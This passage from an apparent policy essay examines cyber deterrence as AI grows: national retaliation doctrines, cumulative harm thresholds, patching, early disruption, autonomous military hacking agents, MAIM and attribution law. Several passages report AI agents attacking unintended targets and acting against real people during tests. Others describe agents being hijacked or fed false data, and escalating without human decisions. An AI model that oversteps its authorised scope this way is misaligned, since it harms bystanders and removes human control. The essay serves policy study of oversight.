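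The EU did not mention AI when it announced the sanctions. The European Commission had addressed it six days earlier in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which described AI as "a defining element of the threat landscape". The plan's main proposals are all forms of denial: testing advanced models before release, giving European defenders access to them, repairing software faster and building more capable AI in Europe.

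The UK judges cyber operations by their effects. In a 2018 speech, Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, said that a cyber operation causing death and destruction on the scale of an armed attack gives the victim a right to self-defence. He argued that disabling an air traffic control system is as unlawful as bombing the control tower if both cause aircraft to crash. For lesser attacks, the UK has relied on public blame and sanctions.

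The UK's strategy is 130 pages, much longer than the American one, and its replacement was overdue in March 2026. Conrad Prince, writing for RUSI, thought the UK was right to put resilience first but had often been weakest at actively countering threats. He expected the new strategy to keep a less aggressive tone than Washington's, although the UK has a credible offensive capability.

### China and Russia

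China and Russia also reserve the right to retaliate, in broad terms. China's 2016 cyberspace security strategy lists military measures, as well as diplomatic, legal and economic ones, as means of defending its sovereignty online. Its Cybersecurity Law is more specific and lets the authorities freeze the assets of foreigners whose attacks have serious consequences. A revision that took effect in January 2026 widened this power from attacks on critical infrastructure to any activity that endangers the country's network security. The revision also added an article on AI, but it concerns developing and supervising the technology.

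In its 2021 national security strategy, Russia claimed the right to take "symmetrical and asymmetrical" measures in response to unfriendly acts that threaten its sovereignty, including ones that use information technology. Its 2024 nuclear doctrine goes further by allowing a nuclear response to an attack on state or military sites that would stop Russia's nuclear forces from responding, without restricting this to physical attacks. Both governments deny most of the operations that others attribute to them, which makes it hard to compare their practice with their doctrine.

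| | What triggers a response | Responses named | AI-enabled attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | No stated level of harm | Offensive cyber operations, sanctions, exposure, means outside cyberspace | No mention |
| NATO | Case by case; cumulative activity may count as an armed attack | "Full range of capabilities" | No mention in the July 2026 statement |
| EU | An attack or attempt that threatens the EU or a member from outside | Statements, diplomatic protests, asset freezes, travel bans | A separate plan, mainly about defence |
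| UK | For self-defence, harm on the scale of an armed attack | Self-defence; public blame and sanctions for lesser attacks | No separate rule in the 2018 position |
| China | For asset freezes, serious consequences | Asset freezes; military and other measures in general terms | No separate rule |
| Russia | Unfriendly acts that threaten sovereignty | "Symmetrical and asymmetrical" measures | Main texts predate AI agents |

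### Do thresholds based on harm already cover AI?

A government could defend this silence by arguing that a threshold based on effects covers every kind of attack, so AI needs no new rule. The argument has three premises:

- Harm is what justifies retaliation, whatever tool caused it.
- A government can judge the harm from an AI-enabled attack as well as the harm from any other.
- Any attack that deserves retaliation does enough harm on its own to reach the threshold.

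The premise that the attacker's choice of tool doesn't matter is sound. Lawyers decide whether an operation is an armed attack by its "scale and effects", and after 11 September 2001 NATO allies accepted that terrorists using non-military means could meet that test. There is little reason to treat a blackout differently because an AI agent opened the circuit breakers. A rule specific to AI could make retaliation harder, because the victim would have to prove that the attacker used AI, which victims can rarely see.

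As with ordinary espionage, the harm is harder to judge when the attacker only steals information, because the victim's systems still work and the damage may appear years later.

The premise about single attacks is the weak one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government considers sanctions once an attack does €10 million of damage, and that a gang can manage 20 small intrusions a month, each costing the victim €50,000. The gang does €1 million of damage a month. With AI agents it manages 400 intrusions a month and does €20 million of damage, but each intrusion still costs the victim only €50,000, so none reaches the threshold. A threshold for each attack limits only the harm from that attack, so the total still grows as AI increases the number of attacks.

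A government can address attacks that each fall below its threshold for retaliation by counting them together. The gang's attacks over the month add up to twice the threshold. NATO accepted this principle in 2021, and CSIS wants the US to adopt it too, by announcing that it will retaliate "for the overall pattern of behavior" and judge proportionality by the costs of the whole pattern.

This could restore deterrence in the hardest case for punishment. In the earlier example, ten attempts on separate victims were worth 180 to the attacker before any penalty, and a single act of retaliation was too small to deter them. If the victims treat the ten attempts as one campaign and retaliate ten times as hard, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 × 1,200 = 240, and the attacker can expect a net loss of 60. But the attacker has to believe the larger threat. If it thinks the chance of a response, $r$,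 is below 0.3, it will again expect to gain from the campaign.

In *The “Aggregated” Accumulation of Events Doctrine* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Brigadier-General Paul Ducheine of the NATO Defence College uses a scenario to show how cumulative counting might apply to an alliance. In the scenario, three incidents hit Europe on one day in December 2031. A compromised phone update disables mobile payments and leads to riots. Ransomware stops trains across the continent, and a collision kills several people. Sabotage cuts the power in Stockholm and then in part of Denmark. Investigators find links to Belarusian internet addresses, a Chechen hacking group close to Russian intelligence, and three saboteurs with Russian and Belarusian diplomatic credentials.

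Ducheine thinks that probably none of the incidents would count as an armed attack on its own, so NATO would have to combine their effects, victims and perpetrators to reach the threshold. Existing legal writing supports combining effects, since it accepts that a series of smaller related incidents with a common purpose can amount to an armed attack. An alliance already treats its members' injuries together. Combining perpetrators is a bolder step, and Ducheine would require signs of a common goal or a coordinated campaign, backed by credible evidence that may take significant time to collect.

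That requirement excludes some of the harm AI is likely to cause. If the 400 intrusions came from ten unrelated gangs that had all bought the same AI attack framework, each gang would have done €2 million of damage. The intrusions would not form a single campaign whose damage could be added up, and nobody could be held responsible for the total. Governments could still prosecute the gangs or make their attacks fail, but there would be no state they could properly threaten with retaliation.

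The existing thresholds are adequate for a single destructive attack, whether or not AI carried it out. For many small attacks, governments need to decide which ones to add together and over what period. NATO hasn't published either rule. Van Weel's argument for ambiguity is a good reason to keep secret the total that would trigger a response, since attackers who knew it would know how much they could do without provoking one. It is a weaker reason to keep the counting rules secret, because a government could announce that it adds up attacks by the same sponsor over a year without revealing that total.

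A threshold of harm also can't show whether anyone intended the harm. Baldoni points out that an AI agent may have followed orders, acted unexpectedly or fallen under someone else's control, and investigators would have to find out which. He proposes a different kind of threshold for the first hours of such a crisis. Governments would agree in advance when a company hosting an agent may suspend it, revoke its access or isolate it, as long as the measures are narrow, reversible and confined to the company's own systems. Anything beyond that would need a public authority. This new rule would be useful because it would allow a response before anyone has established blame or measured the damage.

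### Could AI close the grey zone?

The grey zone is the range of hostile acts short of war, such as espionage, theft and temporary disruption. Cumulative counting addresses the worry that AI will fill it with small attacks. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) raises nearly the opposite worry, that AI will make cyber operations powerful enough to rival physical force, so that they no longer fall within the grey zone.

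They admit that cyber operations have disappointed strategists for three decades. Russia's attacks on Ukrainian communications and energy at the start of the 2022 invasion were limited, and Ukraine recovered quickly. Cyber operations have done more when the attacker was far stronger than the victim, as in Georgia in 2008, but even then they only supported the main effort. When US forces entered Venezuela, Caracas briefly lost electricity, but special operations teams decided the outcome.

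Bahrami and colleagues argue that human limits constrain cyber operations. They cite the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, who argued that an attacker who gains speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two. People can prepare attacks on only so many targets and write only so many exploits, and they need time to replace a tool once the victim has discovered it. If AI agents do this work, an attacker can run more operations at once and replace its tools faster.

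The damage might then last even if each part of it is repairable. Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. Imagine that an attacker disables 12 control systems a day and engineers restore 10. After 50 days, 100 systems are down, although the engineers eventually repair every one. If they could restore 12 a day, no backlog would build up. (The numbers are again invented.)

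The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence yet that AI has produced it. The AISI tests had no defenders trying to restore anything, and Martin had found no surge in real attacks by September 2026. Engineers can use AI too, so recovery may also get faster. The two lead authors work for Dreadnode, which builds AI hacking agents, and for Cisco, which sells AI security products, so both employers benefit if governments take the threat seriously.

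If Bahrami and colleagues are right, the effects-based rule needs less revision, because more campaigns would do enough damage to cross the threshold. Their measure might also help governments assess cumulative effects, since counting the systems still out of service on a given day is easier than adding up the damage from hundreds of separate intrusions.

Threats of cyber retaliation are hard to make credible, partly because a government that reveals a cyber weapon to frighten an adversary also shows the adversary what to repair. In 2023 the US Defense Department conceded that cyber capabilities held in reserve have little deterrent effect on their own. AI may ease this problem, since a government that can find new flaws quickly loses less by revealing one.

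### Do adversaries have reason to believe the threats?

Sean Cairncross, then the US national cyber director, defended the new strategy eleven days after its release by arguing that adversaries' "risk calculus" was wrong. He said they would not threaten American infrastructure with physical force because they know the response "would be rather dramatic", and he wanted them to think the same way about cyberattacks (GovCIO Media & Research, *U.S. Cyber Strategy Aims to Reset Adversaries’ Risk Calculus Amid Iran Threats*, 2026).

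In terms of the inequality, he wanted to raise both $r$ and $L$. But adversaries formed their low estimate of $r$ over many years in which the US rarely retaliated openly, and a declaration alone gives them only a weak reason to revise it. CSIS, which liked the strategy's tone, similarly argued that a strong response to the first attack after an explicit policy takes effect would help set a new tone. It also reported that policymakers in its war games were still unsure how to think about responding to a cyberattack.

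CSIS wants the government to be readier to act before attribution is certain because it considers the risk of blaming the wrong state relatively small. It seems to underestimate that risk, given that Russian operators routed their attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean IP addresses.

Iran provided an early test of this threat. The US had been at war with Iran since late February 2026, and a cyberattack that month or the next on the medical device maker Stryker had alleged links to Iran. But a government already under bombardment has little more to fear from retaliation for a cyberattack, so Iran's behaviour shows little about whether the threat would work in peacetime.

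China is a better test. According to Ferren, the administration had planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign, but paused them to avoid disrupting trade negotiations. This is the most damaging evidence against the strategy's credibility, because the government held back a penalty it had already prepared against the country its intelligence agencies considered the most active threat. It doesn't settle how Washington would respond to a cyberattack that caused a blackout, since a president might accept a trade dispute over a destructive attack but not over espionage.

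Ferren also doubted that the government had the capacity to carry out the strategy. The civilian cyber-defence agency, CISA, had lost about a third of its staff. The State Department had dismantled its cyber bureau, and Cyber Command had to support a war while taking on more disruption campaigns. These shortages affect sanctions less than other kinds of punishment, because sanctions require few cyber operators. But CSIS argued that weak defences undermine retaliation too, because leaders who fear the enemy's next attack will hesitate to strike back.

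Erica Lonergan raised a more basic problem in the RUSI commentary. The title of the first pillar implies that the US can change what adversaries choose to do, but much of the text is about simply defeating them, as advocates of persistent engagement recommend. These aims can conflict because a penalty deters only if the adversary can avoid it by holding back. If the US is going to dismantle an adversary's servers whether or not the adversary attacks, the prospect of losing them gives it no reason to hold back.

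Cairncross had described the strategy as a statement of intent that actions would follow, and some actions did follow. Ferren thought the trade penalties in the March order might change a state's behaviour if the administration were willing to use them. The August memorandum is less relevant to states because it concerns criminal organisations. Lewis had predicted in March that private disruption might work against criminals but not against governments, and recalled that companies had been afraid to use an earlier approval process under President Obama.

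In September Cairncross was still defending the private-sector programme as a way to deter cybercrime, and urging organisations to get the basics of security right (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). He thought that AI had mostly exposed old weaknesses rather than created new ones (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). This view supports deterrence by denial more than deterrence by punishment. By 19 November he was leaving the government, having lost favour as he clashed with other officials over AI security, according to Geller's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (2026). The strategy remains in force, but an adversary could reasonably wonder who will carry it out.

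The EU, by contrast, threatens less and has recently done what it threatened, but it rarely imposes penalties. Before the July package, its cyber sanctions applied to 19 people and seven organisations, according to Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027*. *Cyber-Attacks Regime* (2026), from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, records that the July regulation added eight people and four organisations, which would make 38 in all if none had been removed from the list. The EU's cybersecurity agency counted 11,079 incidents between 2023 and 2024. Most of those were probably not the work of foreign states, so comparing the two figures exaggerates how rare sanctions are, but an ordinary attacker still has little reason to expect one.

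The penalties are also light for some of the people on the list. A Russian intelligence officer who owns nothing in Europe and never travels there loses almost nothing. $L$ may not be close to zero for a company that rents servers to hackers, because it may have customers and bank accounts abroad, so the EU can have more effect by sanctioning the businesses behind the attacks.

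## Stronger defences and early disruption

Few attackers have much reason to fear sanctions, so governments rely heavily on making attacks fail and disrupting attackers before they finish. Neither requires a government to prove which state was responsible. But both depend on speed, and AI has made attackers faster. Defenders have to patch a flaw before someone exploits it, and a raid on an attacker's servers helps only until the attacker replaces them.

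### What the Five Eyes agencies asked for

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cyber-security agencies in the Five Eyes countries warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months. One of the agencies was the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) addresses company boards and executives rather than technicians, and lists five actions that would affect an attacker's calculation in different ways.

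| Action | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|
| Disconnect systems that don't need to be online | Fewer ways in, so a lower chance of success, $s$ |
| Install security updates faster | Less time to use a known flaw |
| Replace or isolate software that its maker no longer supports | Fewer flaws that will never be fixed |
| Limit who can reach critical systems, and check their identity properly | A stolen password opens less |
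| Rehearse the response to a break-in | A smaller gain, $B$, if the aim was disruption |

Rehearsal does less against thieves, since a quick recovery doesn't get the stolen data back.

The agencies conceded that the actions "are not new", and Cybersecurity Dive noted that experts had recommended much the same for decades. The advice is still good, since ordinary precautions would have stopped many of the AI models that reached real systems by accident that summer. But if decades of advice didn't persuade companies to take those precautions, another statement with no money or penalties attached probably won't either. A company that patches slowly bears only part of the harm from a break-in, because its customers and suppliers suffer too.

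Governments have more control over their own networks. The US cyber-defence agency, CISA, now requires federal agencies to rank flaws by urgency and patch some of them in under three days, according to The Record's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm about AI's threat to cybersecurity*.

### Can patches keep up?

A software maker that publishes a patch also tells attackers where the flaw was. From then on, the attacker is trying to build a working exploit before the victim installs the patch. If attackers need 20 days and a company takes 30, the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the company is exposed for 28, and it would have to patch within 12 days to get back to where it started. (The figures are illustrative.)

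The company also has far more patches to install. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 software flaws had been publicly recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Most of these flaws were already in the software, so finding them helps defenders, as long as someone fixes them.

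Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and this share has barely changed. But the total number of recorded flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has also roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. The number of attacks has not necessarily doubled, because criminals may use one flaw against a single victim and another against thousands.

Software flaws take much longer to fix than to find. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of these flaws. The true share may be higher, because some reports were recent and a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating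 the ledger. But "fixed" only means that a patch exists, and users still have to install it.

Rushing to install every patch at once can itself cause outages. In November, a string of outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, whose job includes protecting government networks. There was no evidence that a cyberattack had caused any of them. The US director of national intelligence blamed hurried patching for the outage of some NSA networks, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

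By a rough calculation, testing a patch for two weeks is slightly better than installing it immediately for an average flaw. Suppose an outage does 1 unit of harm, a break-in does 10, and an untested patch causes an outage 1% of the time. The expected harm from installing the patch immediately is then 0.01. Waiting does harm only if attackers exploit the flaw at all (1.4%) and reach the organisation before it finishes testing (say 5%), so the expected harm is 0.014 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.007.

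Once attackers are known to be using the flaw, the 1.4% becomes 100% and the expected loss from waiting rises to 0.5, fifty times the expected loss from hurrying. An organisation that can tell these cases apart gets most of the benefit of fast patching with few of the outages. CISA's ranking system is therefore a better policy than a general order to patch faster. But AI makes ranking harder too, because if attackers can exploit a flaw within hours of its announcement, the first reports of exploitation may come too late to help.

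### Giving defenders the strongest models first

One way to give defenders more time is to let them use a powerful model before attackers can. Anthropic sells two versions of the same model, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone but has strong safeguards against hacking, while organisations in cyber security or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. The hope is that defenders will use a strong model to find and fix flaws before criminals get an equally strong one.

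Early access gives defenders only a limited head start. Open-weight models were already less than a year behind the best closed ones on AISI's cyber tests in 2025, and the gap has since narrowed. If a flaw stays unpatched for longer than that gap, defenders gain nothing from finding it early. Judging from Anthropic's ledger, they are short of people to check reports and write patches rather than models to find flaws. Early access would do more good if it came with money and staff for maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. AI can also write patches, but someone has to check that they don't break anything.

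It is also hard to decide who counts as a defender. The NSA, for example, both protects networks and breaks into them. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that it wanted access to "all the models", according to Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can tell the maker or keep the flaw for its own operations. If it keeps the flaw, someone else may find it, and this becomes more likely as more people acquire models that can search the same code. AI should therefore push agencies towards disclosure, at least for software that their own country relies on.

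Governments can also cut off defenders' access to AI models. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred Anthropic from offering its Mythos and Fable models to foreign users, and the company responded by freezing access almost everywhere. A hospital or bank that relied on one of those models for its defences would have lost it at short notice.

### From "defend forward" to faster disruption

In early disruption, operators find the servers an attacker uses to control hacked machines, then break into those servers, wipe them or have the hosting company shut them down. They may also publish the attacker's tools so other defenders can recognise them. In US "hunt forward" operations, American teams search partner countries' networks, with permission, for intruders who may later enter American networks.

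US policy moved towards early disruption in 2018. That year's Pentagon strategy called for more cyber operations in peacetime as well as in war, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s Updated Cyber Strategy Focuses on ‘Assertively Defending’ U.S. Interests* (2018). The military also gained authority to run cyber operations as a traditional military activity, which made them easier to approve.

Commentators disagree about how much the White House changed US policy on early disruption in March 2026. One contributor to RUSI's collection called the emphasis on pre-emptive disruption a major departure. *Washington's 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations*, published in The Strategist, treats it as an evolution, because Cyber Command had followed a policy of persistent engagement since 2018 and the Biden administration kept it. The second view fits the history better. The change was in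 how openly Washington presents offensive operations as a routine tool of policy.

The administration has also weakened its own defensive agencies, which led Uren (2026), in *Trump's Cyber Strategy… Great, Amazing, The Best Yet*, to ask whether aggressive offence could compensate. It depends mostly on how quickly attackers recover. If operators take $U$ days to find and destroy an attacker's infrastructure, and the attacker takes $R$ days to rebuild it, then the attacker is active for this share of the time:

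$$\frac{U}{U + R}$$

If operators take 30 days to find and destroy an attacker's servers, and the attacker takes 30 days to rebuild them, the attacker is active half the time. If AI agents cut rebuilding to 3 days, the share rises to 30/33, or 91%. To bring it back to half, operators would have to find and destroy each new set of servers within 3 days. This calculation covers only one attacker. Operators would need a hundred such campaigns to disrupt a hundred gangs with rented servers and a ready-made AI attack framework.

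Lori Reynolds, a former head of the Marine Corps' cyber forces, reached a similar conclusion. She said AI was likely to strain persistent engagement, which the military had designed for a small number of sophisticated adversaries, and called it "insufficient by itself", Axios reported. She still wanted US forces to keep engaging adversaries as far from home as possible. Her view seems right. Disruption remains worthwhile against a state group that has spent months building hidden access to a power grid, because AI can't quickly replace that access. It is much less useful against criminals who can quickly start again.

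US forces already lack the capacity to meet demand for cyber operations. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's top civilian official for cyber policy, said on 22 September 2026 that "the demand far exceeds the supply we have" (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). Part of the demand comes from commanders who want cyber operations to support physical attacks, for instance by denying an enemy its data before a battle. Operators who do this work have less time to take down hackers' servers.

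### An overdue strategy and a growing AI budget

Sutton told Congress in April 2026 that her office was writing the Pentagon's first cyber strategy since 2023, and in June she promised that it would contain "a very clear and specific vision" for AI in the cyber force (Breaking Defense, 2026). In September three people familiar with the plan told Defense One to expect it the following week, and a contractor's job posting mentioned an action plan with about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the strategy by early December, so adversaries have to infer its official position on AI agents in offensive operations from budgets and contracts.

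Cyber Command has requested a sharp but possibly temporary increase in AI funding. Its request for the "AI for Cyber Operations" programme rose from $5 million in fiscal year 2026 to $138 million for 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). It expects to need $124 million in 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. The percentage increase is large because the 2026 request was small, and these figures are requests rather than money that Congress has granted. The later fall may mean that the command sees this as a one-time effort to build tools, with the cost of running them in other budgets.

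Most of the programme would make human operators faster. In offence, it would help them choose targets, plan missions and trace dependencies between systems. In defence, it would speed up the analysis of malware that hunt-forward teams bring back. It would also pay for training and for access to language models on classified networks. These tools should shorten $U$ in the formula above.

But the command was not well organised to use them. Matishak (2026) reports in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* that in September, current and former officials couldn't say where the command's AI effort was based, and one described everyone as "doing their own 'home brew' thing". The command had just appointed its second AI chief in about a year.

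The Army plans to give AI more independence. Under Project Griffin, AI agents would read data from the Army's network sensors and take defensive action automatically. Army Cyber Command has also mapped out a whole cyber protection team of agents, including network analysts, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

The programme that goes furthest, ECHOTRIBBLE, would build agents that move through an adversary's systems on their own and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling them temporarily or permanently, or deleting them. The programme is at an early stage, and what outsiders know of it comes from documents for potential contractors, which *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes.

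David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems such a mandate was "incredibly dangerous", because AI systems had already attacked unintended targets. Krueger founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so his opposition is unsurprising, but the evidence supports this particular worry. The agents that acted against real people during AISI's tests that July had only a puzzle to solve, while a military agent would have orders to do damage.

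### What private firms may do

The White House promised to "unleash" private companies against adversary networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that this could mean letting companies "hack back", which could break cybercrime laws and provoke further attacks on them. Or it might mean more of the help that cloud and telecommunications companies already give the Justice Department in taking down botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

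The August memorandum is a compromise that covers only government-approved operations against foreign criminals. This limits the most obvious danger, that a company hits an innocent third party or a foreign government by mistake. But the memorandum does not specify how the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments will divide the work. If a company shuts down a server that Cyber Command was secretly monitoring, the government loses intelligence and the gang learns that someone has found the server.

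Companies own much of the infrastructure that attackers rent, so they can disrupt attacks in ways that governments mostly can't. Cloud providers and AI companies can close attackers' accounts without breaking into foreign networks, as Anthropic could with the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign. This kind of disruption carries little risk of escalation, but it fails against an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machines.

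### Japan's law and Australia's choice

Japan has written early disruption into law. Its parliament passed the Active Cyber Defence Law in May 2025, with the powers due to come fully into force by 2027. The law has three main parts:

- Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious incidents to the government.
- The government may analyse technical data, such as internet addresses, from communications that cross Japan's borders or pass through the country. It may not read their contents, and purely domestic communications are exempt.
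- The police may enter and disable a server that is being used for a serious attack, and the Self-Defence Forces may do so when a foreign attacker is especially capable.

An independent commission must normally approve such an operation in advance, though in an emergency the authorities can inform it afterwards. This is more restrictive than the American approach, and it gives other states a clearer idea of when Japan will act. But an AI agent can finish an intrusion in hours, so the emergency exception could easily become the usual route, and the commission would then mostly review operations that are already over.

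Australia has to decide how far to support the US, an ally that routinely uses offensive cyber operations. In his commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren noted that the US will need allies for access and to avoid interfering with one another's operations. Helping would give Australia some influence over what the US does and maintain intelligence sharing. It would also make Australia a more likely target of retaliation for operations it didn't choose, including from China, its largest trading partner. Refusing might not prevent retaliation, since an adversary may assume that close intelligence partners act together.

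Australia doesn't have to accept or reject everything. After thieves stole customer records from the insurer Medibank in 2022, it set up a permanent police and intelligence operation to disrupt ransomware gangs. It could offer full help against criminals, share warnings about state hackers and insist on approving any peacetime operation that targets a state and runs through Australian networks. But the last condition would be hard to enforce if American AI agents chose their own routes through the internet, perhaps in seconds. Australia would need a promise about how the agents are configured and a way to check that the promise is kept.

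### When both sides automate

Sutton argued in July that US forces have to move "from human speed to machine speed" because an operator can no longer spend hours or days working out what an alert means (*Remarks of Katherine Sutton*, 2026). She left open the question of how autonomous defence could protect systems reliably without creating new risks inside them. The White House strategy calls for AI agents in "disruption", but Just Security, a legal and policy analysis site, argued that offensive agents would need guardrails against loss of control and unintended escalation.

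Intrusions are hard to interpret. Entering a power company's network to look for hackers, to spy or to prepare a blackout begins in much the same way. As Ben Buchanan described in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), when a state breaks into a rival's networks to protect itself, the rival may therefore reasonably see preparations for an attack.

If neither side's AI agents need permission to act, they could escalate a conflict just by following their instructions, without anyone in either government deciding to. For example, an American agent might map a foreign network that contains some hackers' servers. The foreign government's agent might detect this, classify it as an attack and disable the machine it came from. If that machine also handled supplies for a US base, a second American agent might detect an attack on the military and disable several foreign servers in return.

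If each hostile action provokes another with probability $q$, a single mistake leads to $1/(1-q)$ hostile actions on average, counting the first. That is two actions when $q$ is 0.5 and ten when $q$ is 0.9. People lower $q$ because they can decide that an incident was a mistake, or that it isn't worth answering. They also slow the exchange enough for one government to telephone the other.

States have broken into each other's networks for decades, and this has very rarely led to armed conflict. But in nearly all those cases people made the decisions, often with days or weeks to think, so the record is weak evidence about AI agents that respond within seconds.

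Attackers can also hijack AI agents. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," an Army official said in DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026). A third party that took control of one country's agent, or fed it false data, might provoke a clash between that country and another. Russia used North Korean internet addresses as cover in 2018, and a captured American agent would provide better cover.

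The usual argument against requiring human approval is that it gives up the speed that made automation attractive. This argument is strong for defence inside one's own network, where waiting for a manager could let an intruder spread, while isolating a government laptop by mistake would only inconvenience an employee for about an hour. It is much weaker for operations on someone else's network, where mistakes can hurt strangers and delay usually does less harm. Many disruption campaigns take weeks to prepare, so a few hours for approval would make little difference.

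| Action | Sensible default |
|---|---|
| Isolate or restore a machine on one's own network | The agent acts and people review it later |
| Collect information on a foreign network | People approve the targets and limits first |
| Disable or delete something on a foreign network | A named person approves each operation |
| Affect power, water, hospitals or military command | Political leaders approve |

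Human approval can become a formality if an officer has to approve a thousand steps an hour, because the officer will approve nearly all of them without reading them. It works better to have the officer make only a few important decisions, such as which networks an agent may enter and what it may destroy there, and to enforce those limits in software that the agent can't change. The spies who used Claude in 2025 also kept the most important decisions for themselves. If attackers with few legal worries found this useful, a military could presumably do it too.

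### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Early disruption is easy to confuse with a proposal to sabotage rivals' AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argued that no state would let a rival gain overwhelming power through AI if it could prevent it. Each state would threaten to sabotage any project that came close, which would deter them all from trying.

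The two policies can use the same hacking tools, but early disruption targets the servers of someone who is attacking or about to attack, while MAIM would target the data centres and training runs of a state that may not have attacked anyone. A government might begin by spying on a project, then covertly corrupt its training and, if that failed, attack the data centre or its power supply. This is mostly deterrence by denial, since a state has little reason to start a project that will probably fail. The threat is also more credible than a threat of nuclear war, because the state making it would run less risk of its own destruction.

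Critics objected that MAIM has no clear red line. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a rival might not know that a project had become dangerous until it was too late to stop it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has often worked without perfectly clear red lines, and that states could focus on one particularly dangerous step, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds the next.

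The reply is only partly convincing. Vague lines can deter, as NATO's undefined threshold for cyberattacks is meant to, but they work best when both sides can see what has happened. Companies hand research over to AI gradually and in private, so two governments could disagree in good faith about whether one of them had crossed the line. One might then sabotage a project that the other considered ordinary.

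Pursuing both policies at once would make intrusions even harder to interpret. If a Chinese cloud provider found an American agent in its data centre, it would have to guess whether the agent was looking for a criminal's rented server or preparing to ruin a training run. Washington could reduce that risk by promising to keep its disruption operations out of AI data centres. But MAIM depends on access to those data centres, so a government that relied on it could hardly make that promise.

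## Attribution and responsibility when an AI system attacks

A government that finds a hostile AI agent in its networks needs to know which machines the attack came from, who directed it, and which state, if any, is legally responsible. Each question needs different evidence. For example, an agent might run on a server in Brazil that a criminal in Romania rented with money from another country's intelligence service. Finding the server requires forensic work, identifying the criminal may require payment records, and proving the link to the intelligence service may require information from a human source.

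*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of attribution. Technical attribution concerns machines and methods, legal attribution concerns states, and political attribution is a government's public accusation, which may rest on intelligence or strategic judgment. An accusation alone doesn't entitle a government to take countermeasures, which are acts that would be illegal if the other state had not broken the law first.

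### When a state is responsible

Lawyers usually start from the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles that largely reflects customary law. The simplest case is an attack by a state organ, such as a military cyber command. The state is responsible for whatever its organs do in their official capacity, even when they disobey orders. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the state remains responsible when an officer uses official systems to disable another country's power grid without authorisation.

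A state is also responsible for the acts of companies to which its law gives governmental powers. These could include the firms that Washington approves under its August memorandum, even if they exceed their approval.

Most hackers who work for states have no official mandate, so a state answers for them only if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Courts have disagreed about what control means. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the specific operation. In 1999, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, which a state met if it supported the group and helped to plan its activities. Chen and colleagues think the looser test may suit cyberattacks better but has not yet become law for them, and many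 hacker collectives are too disorganised to meet it.

A government is not legally responsible for hackers' attacks just because it shelters the hackers, pays them or gives them tools. AI makes the rule about tools more important, because a hacking tool used to need a skilled user and an AI agent can supply much of the skill. If a government gave a gang a powerful model and the computers to run it but let the gang choose its targets, that alone would not make the government legally responsible for the attacks.

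AI agents also weaken the test of instructions. Suppose an intelligence service hires a gang to copy files from a ministry, and the gang's AI agent also shuts down a hospital. The service is not responsible for acts beyond its instructions, so it can say it asked only for the files. It could not use that excuse if its own officers had run the agent, so unpredictable agents give states another reason to hire outsiders.

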